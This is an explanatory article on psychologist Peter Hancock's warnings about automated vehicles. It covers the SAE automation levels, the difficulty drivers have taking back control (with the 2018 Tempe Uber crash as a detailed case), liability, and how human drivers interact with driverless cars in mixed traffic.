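# Peter A. Hancock's warnings about automated and autonomous vehicles

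## Who Hancock is and what he wrote about self-driving cars

Peter A. Hancock is a psychologist at the University of Central Florida. He works in human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and how to design machines to suit them. Since the early 1990s he has written about what happens to drivers and driving when computers take control of cars. RoSPA's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a briefing from the British accident-prevention charity, defines an automated vehicle as one that can drive itself safely without human input for at least part of a journey. Hancock doubts that anyone has shown that such vehicles will crash less than people do, a hope behind much of the enthusiasm for them. He also doubts that a driver who has stopped driving can take back control in time when the machine fails, and he expects trouble on roads where automated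 cars mix with human drivers who negotiate by eye contact and courtesy.

Hancock is a Pegasus Professor at the university, where he belongs to the Department of Psychology and the Institute of Simulation and Training. Much of his research concerns the limits of human performance. In 1989 he and Joel Warm proposed a model of stress and sustained attention. The following year he and three colleagues published a study of the workload that different manoeuvres place on a driver, and in 2003 he co-wrote another on drivers who use a phone during a critical manoeuvre. He has also studied trust in machines. In 2011 he and five colleagues published a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) of what makes people trust robots. In his writing on cars, he repeatedly considers what a design leaves the person inside to do.

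### From intelligent highways to driverless cars

In 1992 Hancock and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied how people work with automation, published a paper on human factors and safety in "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", then the name for plans to put computers and communications into cars and roads. In 1998 he co-wrote a driving-simulator study of how fatigue and automation impair drivers. *Automation: how much is too much?* came out in 2014 and *Imposing limits on autonomous systems* in 2017, both in the journal *Ergonomics*.

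In 2018 Hancock wrote two essays for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* questioned the safety claim, and *Self-driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions*, published in April, discussed human-driven and automated cars sharing the road.

Hancock's next article, *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles* (2019), drew the most response from his own field. He notes that people already ride in fully automatic machines, such as lifts, escalators and airport trams, but that such technology is new to public roads and everyday personal travel. He worries in particular about who is responsible when a system performs imperfectly. In *Driving Into the Future*, Hancock (2020) explains that the traditional view of liability treats the driver as in control and therefore at fault. If a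 court considers the whole system instead, responsibility may spread to the manufacturer and its subcontractors, against their interests. In *Some pitfalls*, he also tells ergonomists who design advanced machines that public concern about self-driving cars will make their work more prominent, and that they should prepare for effects throughout society.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published another of Hancock's articles online in January 2019, written with Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jack Stewart, who was a journalist at *Wired*. The agenda for a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on science communication, held in Washington in November 2017, lists all three in a one-hour "Science in the News" session on artificial intelligence and driverless cars. Olson (2018), in *The Science of Science Communication III*, reports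 that more than 550 people attended the colloquium and that a special issue of PNAS was to follow.

In *On the future of transportation*, Hancock, Nourbakhsh and Stewart (2019) start from the premise that automated vehicles already travel on the highways of the United States and many other countries, so the debate over whether to introduce them is over. They ask how the vehicles will affect transport systems, social life and individual users, and whether they should be fully automatic or stay under some form of direct human control. They also ask how mobility will change as automated vehicles first share the roads and then dominate them, how the public will keep up with what the vehicles can do, and how science, and news of it on social media, will influence events. Hancock cited the article in 2020 for its advice that a society should choose its transport strategy on a factual assessment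 of what automation gains, regardless of what sellers of advanced vehicles advertise.

Writing alone, Hancock was less willing to treat the matter as settled. In *Driving Into the Future* (September 2020), he asked what practical need automated vehicles serve, given that the world has no shortage of people able to drive. He also criticized how engineers classify automation and predicted how human driving will end. He has since co-written narrower work, including *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles* (Tabone, de Winter and colleagues, 2021), which collects expert views on what the technology means for road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

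### The SAE levels and Hancock's objections

SAE International, an engineering society, rates vehicles from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving is automated. The examples below are all from roads in 2026.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives. The car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. | A car with lane-departure warning |
| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed, and the person does everything else. | Adaptive cruise control on its own, which keeps a distance from the car in front |
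| 2, partial automation | The car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road throughout. | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3, conditional automation | The person may stop watching but must take over when the car asks. | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, on some motorways |
| 4 | The car does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions and needs nobody in reserve. | Waymo's robotaxis, hired cars with nobody at the wheel |
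| 5 | The car does all the driving wherever a person could drive. | None |

Chris Heckman, who directs a robotics group at the University of Colorado Boulder, puts most modern cars at level 2, which is easy to confuse with level 3. Transport Energy Strategies' *Do You Trust Automated Cars?* (2021) reported that Honda had released the first car with certified level 3 technology in March of that year, and explained level 3 as meaning that the car can steer, accelerate and brake without the driver. A level 2 car can do all of that too, but level 3 also lets the driver look away. The World Economic Forum's *Look no hands* (2019) warned of the same confusion, saying that features such as Autopilot need an alert driver with hands on the wheel and that calling the cars "self-driving" may put people at risk.

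That warning would be hard to state without some scale, and Hancock grants that SAE's is useful. He traces the thinking behind it to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who in the 1970s set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a task. Hancock objects to what people who use SAE's scale infer from its numbers.

Level 0 on the SAE scale stands for "no automation", yet cars had cruise control, a form of automation, long before anyone planned intelligent highways. This objection to a scale meant only to classify systems is a dispute over a label. SAE counts a system as driving automation only if it keeps responding to the road, and older cruise control doesn't qualify because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does.

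Whole numbers also make the steps between levels look equal, which Hancock says is false, especially when levels 2 and 3 are compared with level 4. He is right, because at level 4 the car no longer needs a person in reserve, a far larger change than adding steering to speed control between levels 1 and 2. But a classification only has to put the levels in order, just as hotel stars rank hotels without each star adding the same amount of comfort. Hancock himself doubts that anyone at SAE meant the steps to be equal.

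Hancock's objection to the boundaries between levels is stronger. He argues that the levels blend into one another and that some elements of level 2 connect directly to level 4. This would be a flaw even in a pure classification, because categories are supposed to be distinct. SAE partly answers the objection by assigning a level to whichever feature is in use, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip without any overlap in the definitions. But the driver still has to know which level applies at each moment.

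Hancock objects that engineers have turned a description of driving automation into a roadmap. Progress then means moving from level 0 to level 5, and full autonomy becomes the goal without anyone having argued for it. The classification doesn't require this reading, but people do read it that way. CU Boulder describes many carmakers as pursuing level 3 or 4 "as stepping stones", with level 5 still a distant dream. Hancock's objection is therefore sound as a criticism of how the industry uses the levels, but it doesn't undermine their definitions.

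Hancock also rejects the idea that control is a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever the machine gains. He would rather designers treat machines as team-mates and look for arrangements in which both gain. The SAE scale assigns parts of the driving to the person or the car, so it can hardly avoid treating control as a fixed sum, and Hancock concedes that this assumption breaks down only when one looks beyond momentary control of the vehicle to transport as a whole. He could have made a stronger case with automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver in charge and adds a protection the driver lacked. SAE puts it at level 0, so a car full of such aids gets the same rating as a car with none. This is tolerable in a classification, but it becomes a serious omission when a manufacturer or ministry uses the levels to measure progress.

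Hancock still uses the levels. His argument about handover, the return of control from car to person, concerns levels 2 and 3. At these levels the driver monitors the car and is subject to the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch.

### The end of human driving

Hancock expects drivers to disappear, as gas-lighters and switchboard operators did, except in a few places where enthusiasts keep driving alive, much as hobbyists now run steam trains. He thinks the change will show first in professional transport, where the pressure to optimise is strongest, and will spread to private cars once the gains there run out. He expects each generation to grow up with less experience of driving, until children ask what a driver was. As early signs he points to lower vehicle ownership among younger people, ride-hailing services and the drop in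 travel during the 2020 pandemic, though he allows that ownership trends vary by region.

Hancock sets no date for his forecast, so it cannot be proved wrong in any particular year. He writes that the move from manual control to full automation will come in jumps, but elsewhere that the transition will be long, because people own cars for pleasure as well as use and will keep the old ones running. Both can be true if commercial fleets convert abruptly while private owners hold out, which is roughly the order he describes. Waymo's robotaxis, a commercial service, fit that order. Many people were reluctant to use automated vehicles when he wrote. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey that Transport Energy Strategies cites, half of the respondents said they would not use one if they had the chance, and 2% said they would buy one right away.

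The loss of freedom disturbs Hancock most about this future. He argues that no autonomous car will be fully autonomous, because it will belong to a transport system that has to track where each vehicle comes from, where it is going and when. Trips between home, work and the grocery store will be pre-programmed, and the system will handle any other trip as an exception. He does not regret that robbers would find getaways harder, but friends would also find it harder to arrange a surprise party, since the guest of honour could look up where everyone was heading. Though he admits the example is a little childish, people do sometimes want to go somewhere without anyone knowing. He thinks only careful legislation can stop automated vehicles from narrowing that freedom, as video surveillance already has.

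Hancock's privacy argument depends more on central coordination than on automation. A robotaxi company has to know where its passengers get in and out, but so does a ride-hailing company with human drivers. A privately owned car that steers by its own sensors does not have to report its location to anyone unless its maker or the law requires it. The argument therefore relies on Hancock's prediction that companies and governments will organise traffic as a single integrated system.

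Hancock also fears the loss of driving itself. He calls it a declaration of personal expression and one of the last everyday skills that still demand continuous control, when most others have been reduced to clicks and button presses. People can choose how much of the driving to do while automation is optional, but they lose that choice if it becomes compulsory, which Hancock sees as a step towards enforced conformity. Some people who work on the technology describe a similar prospect as a benefit. An engineer in the interview study *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* said that the systems "educate people", because the car won't overtake recklessly or accelerate too fast.

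Hancock defends the freedom of drivers, and people who cannot drive may have different priorities. *Emerging Technologies With Potential Care and Support Applications for Older People*, a literature review, includes self-driving vehicles among the technologies that could meet some of older people's transport needs, though much depends on how far driving can be automated. Hancock's side-by-side table of advantages lists joy and fulfilment under human control but has no entry for passengers without a licence.

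Hancock thinks the long-term victory of automated vehicles on the roads "is basically already decided", although the race is still in progress. He disputes most of the reasons that promoters give for wanting that outcome. On safety, he asks for data that compare people and machines under exactly the same conditions. On efficiency, he accepts that automated cars can travel in tight convoys a few feet apart, but says the effect on the rest of the traffic remains largely unproven. He expects employers to absorb the free time that passengers are supposed to gain, so that people will work during their commute.

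Hancock can consistently predict that driverless cars will succeed and deny their merits. He expects them to succeed because praising human drivers does not sell driverless cars, and because institutions seldom go back to an older system when a new one disappoints. But his warning that people cannot take back control in time at levels 2 and 3 gives anyone who takes it seriously a reason to hurry towards the future he fears, since developers can respond by building level 4 cars that never require a driver to take over.

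### How his own field answered

*Ergonomics* published commentaries on *Some pitfalls*, along with a reply from Hancock. One was *The horse has bolted!* by Paul Salmon, a human-factors researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland. Salmon (2019) called on human factors and ergonomics to "catch up" with autonomous vehicles and other advanced forms of automation. He made this the responsibility of ergonomists, whereas Hancock had focused much of his effort on the promises made by the people who sell the cars.

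By then Hancock had been publishing on the subject for 27 years, and in his reply he saw a different challenge, which was to carry what ergonomists know beyond their journals. He found that the commentaries generally agreed with him, despite some disputes over specifics, and he took this as a sign of the discipline's internal strength. But agreement within one discipline is weak evidence that he is right, since the commentators had much the same training and the same concern for the person at the controls.

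Hancock sent the article, the commentaries and his rejoinder to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Musk had not answered by the time of publication, which Hancock attributed to the demands of running a major technology company.

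## When the driver must take back control

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat while the car drove itself along a mapped route. Her job was to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to step in if the car went wrong. Drivers of level 2 cars have much the same duty.

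The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and a camera facing the operator. Six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. At 5.6 seconds, with the car doing 44 mph, its radar detected Herzberg and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds, the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, it detected an object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it. At 1.2 seconds, it registered an emergency but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert during that second, though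 she looked up at about the time it began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She began to steer at 0.02 seconds, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but according to its log she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and according to her phone records she was streaming a television show. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She looked down for 34% of the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads that night, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely reviewed the video of the one who remained.

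Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was handing over control, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. This showed that she could respond to an alarm. In the emergency, Uber relied on her to notice the danger unprompted, and the alarm came too late for anyone to act on it.

The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With no help from the driver, the factory system avoided a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a human driver with Volvo's automatic braking as a backup would have done better that night than Uber's system did with a human as its backup.

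### Why Hancock expects handovers to fail

Hancock argues that once the car steers and controls its speed, the driver becomes a passive monitor, a job for which he has called people "magnificently disqualified." Drivers in this role are subject to the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more and react more slowly over time.

Hancock allows that the crew of a large container ship, and to a lesser extent that of an airliner, might regain control in time after the automation fails. Donald Norman, a design researcher, points out that airline pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and at cruising height they have that long. A driver may have only a fraction of a second. Hancock considers the danger greatest in dense traffic and on fast roads. He adds that new automation brought a temporary rise in failures even at sea and in the air, so he expects one on the roads too.

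Hancock has levels 2 and 3 in mind, and the argument applies differently to each. The vigilance decrement bears directly on level 2. It does not apply to a level 3 driver who is reading or watching a film when the car signals for a takeover, because that driver has not been monitoring the road. Instead, the driver has to work out from scratch what is happening on the road. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a 2026 study, links the time this takes directly to the risk of a crash.

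### How badly people watch

Joost de Winter, who studies automated driving at Delft University of Technology, questioned the claim that people are poor monitors in his commentary on Hancock's 2019 article. He argued that this belief comes from laboratory tasks with signals that researchers had made very hard to detect. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a marker move round a dial in small steps and had to report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They could miss the jump by blinking. In 1963 Loeb and Binford had people listen to background noise for 100 minutes and report when it grew louder. The listeners missed about 70% of the signals 0.6 decibels above the background, but only about 1% of those 2.1 decibels above it. De Winter concluded that people can keep watch for a long time if the signals are reasonably obvious.

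The experiment supports him on that point, but its result applies only partly to driving. People can hear a sound wherever they are looking, and Loeb and Binford's listeners had nothing else to do. A stopped lorry is obvious to a driver facing it, but a driver reading a message won't see it. The Tempe operator's main failing was that she stopped watching the road, which is a different problem from missing a signal while watching for it.

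De Winter answered this too, arguing that people also look away when they drive themselves. If a driver without automation fails to see an obstacle ahead, the car hits it. In an automated car, the same lapse leads to a crash only if the machine fails at the same moment. Suppose drivers miss one hazard in 100 when they do the driving and one in three when they supervise a machine, roughly the share of the time that the Tempe operator spent looking down. The automated car still crashes less often as long as the machine fails on fewer than three hazards in 100.

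That calculation treats the lapses of the person and the machine as independent, but darkness or glare can defeat both at once. It also counts only hazards that a human driver would have met anyway, although a machine can create new ones by braking for no reason or running a red light. De Winter's argument shows that poor monitoring need not make a car more dangerous overall, but whether it does depends on failure rates that neither he nor Hancock supplied.

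Hancock and De Winter are closer on vigilance than their exchange suggests. In a 2013 article in *American Psychologist*, Hancock argued that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by treatment. In his view, people's attention fails because designers give them dull displays and no control over the task, not because they are inherently unable to keep watch. De Winter also blamed the task, and concluded that better warnings and software would solve the problem. Hancock's 2020 article gives the decrement as a reason to doubt levels 2 and 3 altogether. His earlier work would support a narrower claim, that carmakers have recreated the kind of task in which people do worst.

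Automation can also free a driver's attention. De Winter cited a military study in which operators spotted targets along a route faster when the vehicle drove itself. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink later qualified this point, writing that awareness improves if the driver has a motive to stay attentive. They listed loss of awareness first among six pitfalls of automation. Another was the loss of manual skill, for which they found little direct evidence. In a 1958 experiment on keeping a model plane level, people who returned after a gap of one or two years did worse for the first 15 minutes, and a driver in an emergency does not have that long to warm up.

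Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, also commented on Hancock's article. She has argued for years that the more reliable automation becomes, the less its supervisors know what is going on and the less able they are to take over. Similarly, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that the more of a task a machine did, the worse people performed when it failed. This complicates de Winter's remedy, because better software makes failures rarer but leaves the driver less prepared for each one. Total harm can still fall if failures become rare enough. Norman wrote his commentary with Colleen Emmenegger. He and two other colleagues had earlier argued that the middle levels of automation may be more hazardous than the highest, since they depend on a person staying alert for long periods.

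### The temporal paradox

Even an alert driver needs time to take over from an automated car. De Winter and his co-authors cite a 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments, in which drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 60 mph, a car travels about 73 metres in that time.

This figure probably understates how long drivers need. Experimenters usually stop timing when the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, and *ELI*, a 2026 study of a conversational assistant for drivers, warns that people may take control quickly without understanding the traffic around them or why the car asked. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, which reports tests in real cars in 2025, used young, experienced drivers who stayed attentive throughout, and for that reason describes its times as short reference values. Norman puts the time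 to notice a problem and understand it at 10 seconds or more, during which a car at 60 mph travels at least 268 metres.

Hancock argues that this shortage of time creates what he calls a temporal paradox. A driver needs a few seconds to take over, but many dangers on the road become visible only when less time than that remains. A useful warning would therefore have to come before anyone could perceive the danger. But a driver who could perceive it that early would avoid it in the ordinary way, and the handover would be unnecessary.

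He applies the paradox to human foresight, but it also applies to the machine's. A car that could predict four seconds in advance that a pedestrian would step out could simply brake. This reasoning is hard to dispute for sudden failures. In Tempe the software did not detect its error until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it had no basis for a useful warning any earlier.

The paradox fails when a car can predict that it will need help but can't do the driving itself. A car's map may show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, even though the car can't drive in the town beyond. For this reason, Uber's car gave an early alert when it was about to leave its mapped area. In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) point out that the same applies to heavy rain or worn lane markings. They agree with Hancock that the middle levels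 push people into a role they are bad at, with too little to do while monitoring and too much when taking over. They propose that the car continually estimate both its own fitness to drive and the driver's, predict when either will decline, and pass control to whichever is fit. If neither is, the car should stop safely. They call a standstill an unsatisfactory outcome that designers should work to prevent, and a car stopped in a live motorway lane is itself a hazard.

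Regulators have taken a similar approach to level 3. Under the United Nations regulation for such systems, a car that requests a takeover must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself, and it must respond to an imminent collision without waiting for the driver. In December 2024, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for speeds of up to 95 km/h, at which a car travels 264 metres in 10 seconds. A car that meets these requirements avoids most of the paradox, because it requests a takeover for limits it can detect in advance and handles sudden emergencies itself. Level 2 lacks this protection, since the driver is responsible for noticing all of the car's mistakes.

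### Command by negation

If manufacturers insist on levels 2 and 3, Hancock suggests borrowing an arrangement from aviation called command by negation. The car takes command, announces by voice or on a display what it is doing, and proceeds unless the driver objects. He compares this to the legal maxim that silence gives consent.

The advantage of command by negation is that the car acts even when the driver does nothing. Uber's car relied on its operator to act in an emergency, so her inattention left Herzberg unprotected. Under command by negation, the car would have braked unless the operator stopped it. Automatic emergency braking already works in roughly this way.

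Hancock nevertheless doubts that a veto will suffice, because he expects drivers to have too little time for any action they take after regaining control to succeed. Drivers must understand the situation to use a veto. If they have not been following the road, they cannot judge in one second that the car is wrong to swerve, nor can they take the wheel and swerve better in that time. A veto suits slower decisions, such as whether to overtake. It is also useless against an error like the one in Tempe, where for several seconds the car planned nothing that anyone could have vetoed.

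Another way to avoid handovers is to have the driver and the car steer together. In haptic shared control both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver feels what the car is about to do and can push against it. This resembles the teamwork that Hancock prefers to a division of control. De Winter and colleagues disagreed about it. One thought it would remedy the pitfalls of automation, while another thought that handing control back and forth had more potential to improve road safety. They settled on shared control for moderately complex surroundings and alternating control for simple ones. Handovers would therefore still happen on motorways, where speeds are highest.

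### Evidence from cars on the road

Crash data offer little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. Koopman (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told a congressional committee that it is a convenience feature, and that the documented safety gains come from other technology in the same cars. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found little sign that the feature prevented crashes. These findings weaken the hope that a person and a machine together will be safer than either alone. They don't establish Hancock's stronger fear that partial automation will cause more crashes.

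People who work in transport now share much of his concern. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 specialists polled in ten countries named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising exaggerates what the systems can do. Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for the survey, which measures opinion and so cannot show how many crashes misuse causes.

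Official investigators are asking how much time drivers have to respond, as well as whether they are paying attention. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's Full Self-Driving software, a level 2 system despite its name, had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. The regulator is asking, among other things, what warning drivers get of such manoeuvres and how long they have to react. In China, regulators are considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

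Carmakers usually respond by monitoring the driver. Sensors check for hands on the wheel, or a camera follows the driver's eyes, and the car sounds a warning when attention wanders. Researchers are also trying to judge whether a driver is ready to take over. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a 2026 review, covers cameras, physiological measurements and vehicle data. Such monitoring would probably have caught the Tempe operator, who looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. It helps less with a driver who faces the road while thinking of something else, and it cannot lengthen the time between a machine's error and a crash.

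### Who is responsible after a failed handover

Hancock observes that the traditional rule of blaming the driver suits manufacturers. If a car formally requires a person to take over, that rule still applies even when the person had no realistic chance of doing so. Hancock expects liability to influence whether companies choose driverless cars or cars that assist a driver.

The criminal case after the Tempe crash supported Hancock's warning. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, though the NTSB found that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash and to the operator's long distraction. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

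A civil case in Florida went differently. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

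The jury found the driver mostly at fault but still ordered the manufacturer to pay heavy damages. If other juries decide similarly, having a human driver will protect companies from liability much less than Hancock supposed. One verdict cannot settle that, and this case was an imperfect test of handover because the driver was pressing the accelerator and the car never asked him to take over.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and makes the company behind the system responsible instead. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. Whether a driver is guilty of an offence could therefore depend on how many seconds regulators think a person needs to take over.

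## When human drivers and automated cars share the road

A level 4 car avoids the handover problem, but it still has to share the road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Hancock wrote about this in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, in an essay that Scientific American reprinted as *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions*. He started from an 80-year-old paper by the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks.

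### The field of safe travel

Gibson and Crooks described driving in terms of a minimum stopping zone and a field of safe travel. The stopping zone is the distance a car needs to stop once the driver slams on the brakes. The field consists of the paths the driver perceives as open and free of hazard at a given moment. A driver is safe as long as the stopping zone fits inside the field.

Suppose a van blocks a dry town street 40 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. Under hard braking the car stops in about 13 metres, well short of the van. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 60 mph the car needs about 51 metres and would hit the van however hard the driver braked.

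The driver also travels some distance before the brakes come on. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 mph, she covers another 20 metres and needs 33 in all. An automated car that reacts in half a second needs only about 20. It could still be doing 30 mph 25 metres from the van and stop in time, while a human driver at that speed and distance could not. A pedestrian beside the van would think the automated car was coming much too fast, even though it could still stop.

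Hancock argues that people and automated cars will misjudge each other because they perceive the road and respond to it differently. Automated cars use lasers, radar and GPS as well as cameras. They often respond faster than people, but sometimes far more slowly if they need human help. People predict what another car will do by assuming that its driver sees and reacts roughly as they would.

His first example is a stop sign. People need the pause because it lets them look around without steering. An automated car can scan its whole surroundings in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't need to stop or even slow down. But people nearby would be alarmed if it rolled through, because they assume human rules still apply.

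Hancock also describes a driver merging from a side street onto a busy road, who catches another driver's eye to ask for room and is let in. When he wrote, nobody had established how a person should have this exchange with a self-driving car, which would follow its programmed rules and have little ability to interpret such informal requests.

The car at the stop sign breaks a rule that it doesn't need, and a developer can prevent this by programming it to stop. The merge is harder because the car there has only rules to follow, and no traffic law specifies when one driver should do another a favour.

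Hancock's remaining example is the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was across the road. He suggests, as a possible part of the cause, that some sensors could have detected the trailer while others probably missed it because it was backlit or too high off the ground. The crash shows that machines can fail in ways people don't expect of one another, but it was a failure to detect an obstacle rather than a misunderstanding between road users. Autopilot is also a level 2 system, so the crash is at least as much an example of the problem of supervision.

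### Courtesy and attribution error

In 2020 Hancock added attribution error, which in this setting means reading human motives into a machine's behaviour. A driver who sees an automated car hesitate at a junction may mistake the pause for an offer to let her go first. He pointed out that drivers at junctions without signs or signals often settle who goes first by eye contact, and that courtesy and etiquette guide them as well as law. He wrote that automated cars had none of this, and he saw little sign that customers were asking for it.

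Hancock compares the problem to driving in a foreign country, which can be stressful because the unwritten assumptions differ. Visitors do adapt, so the comparison also suggests a limit to his worry. Adapting to mixed traffic could be harder, however, because drivers may meet cars from several companies, each with its own software, instead of one set of local habits.

During the long transition that Hancock predicts, planners could give automated and human-driven cars separate areas or hours. He thinks planners will try this in pursuit of efficiency, but that drivers will resist because they will want to go where and when they like.

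### What Hancock claims

Hancock's central warning is conditional, though the essay's title leaves out the condition. If people and machines drive only according to their own, very different abilities to perceive and respond, he writes, "then conflicts and collisions will be almost inevitable." He says each side will have to understand the other much better to share the road safely.

Hancock doesn't say how often collisions will happen in mixed traffic, or when, and he doesn't compare them with the collisions that human drivers already have with one another. At the end of the essay he makes a looser claim, that injuries and deaths are almost inevitable with any new technology on the roads and that such problems may arise wherever people and automated systems share space. A single crash would be enough to support that claim, so it isn't very informative. A more useful claim to test is that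 misunderstandings between people and machines cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened. By 2020 Hancock was more cautious, and asked whether the mismatch would necessarily lead to conflict and collision.

The condition could fail if developers trained cars to drive as people expect. Hancock thinks this will happen to some extent. He notes that animals in a herd and people in a crowd keep out of each other's way without formal rules. He says engineers are building similar principles into commercial aircraft and will almost certainly build them into driverless cars too.

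*Confident but incomplete*, a 2026 study of where drivers look at T-junctions, warns that strict obedience to traffic rules may surprise and frustrate human drivers and sometimes contribute to accidents. It describes a deadlock that can arise where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. A car leaving the side road must wait for the car on its right, which wants to turn left into the side road. That car must wait for oncoming traffic, and the oncoming car must wait for the one leaving the side road. The rules give none of the three priority, so somebody has to offer to wait or start to move, and a car that only follows rules could wait indefinitely.

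Another remedy is to put signals on the outside of the car, such as a light that shows when it is giving way. These could replace a nod or a wave if manufacturers agreed on what the signals meant. Labelling a car as automated seems to do less. In a 2020 driving-simulator study by Fuest and colleagues, a label on the car in front had little effect on participants, who responded mainly to how that car drove, but they said that labels would make them feel safer.

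### How people behave around automated cars

People could also learn how automated cars behave, but this may not make them safer. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, argued that better brakes alone do not make driving safer, because the driver soon learns that the stopping zone is shorter and keeps only the same relative margin. A driver who learns that automated cars always brake for her could likewise pull out in front of them more readily.

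A controlled field test in the Netherlands provides some evidence of this. In the test, 18 people drove near a car that appeared to be automated, though a person was secretly driving it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car. The sample is small and the drivers knew they were in an experiment, but this is the kind of adaptation Gibson and Crooks would have predicted.

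Pedestrians may react differently. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, a 2025 survey, asked people how they would behave in several traffic situations. In two of the three pedestrian scenarios, they said they would be more cautious with an automated car than with a human-driven one. The survey attributes the exception to a belief that automated cars obey traffic rules more strictly. Its findings contradict an earlier study and reflect expected rather than actual behavior. If the answers are accurate, pedestrians' distrust protects them for now, but some of that protection may disappear as they get used to the cars.

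Recordings from real roads show how hard it is to tell whether people have changed their behaviour. Human drivers follow automated cars at shorter headways, leaving less time between the car in front and their own. *Beyond behavioural change*, which analysed data from Lyft's automated cars, found that three separate mechanisms contributed to the shorter headways, and it stressed how much steady, uniform driving helps people follow closely and reliably. A driver can stay closer to a car that rarely changes speed without having decided to take a risk, so shorter headways are not necessarily a sign of recklessness or misplaced trust.

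In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang found a similar pattern in data released by Waymo. People drove more steadily behind an automated car, mainly because its own speed varied less, but they were less responsive in slowing down. Their safety did not change. At least for ordinary car-following, this result counts against the idea that an automated car makes the drivers around it more dangerous.

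### Who hits whom

Crash reports are a more direct test. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only 22 of the 159, and was probably the main contributor in 23.

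They could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, none on motorways, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often per mile. The 40% figure is uncertain because there were so few cases, and the data are compatible with anything from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase.

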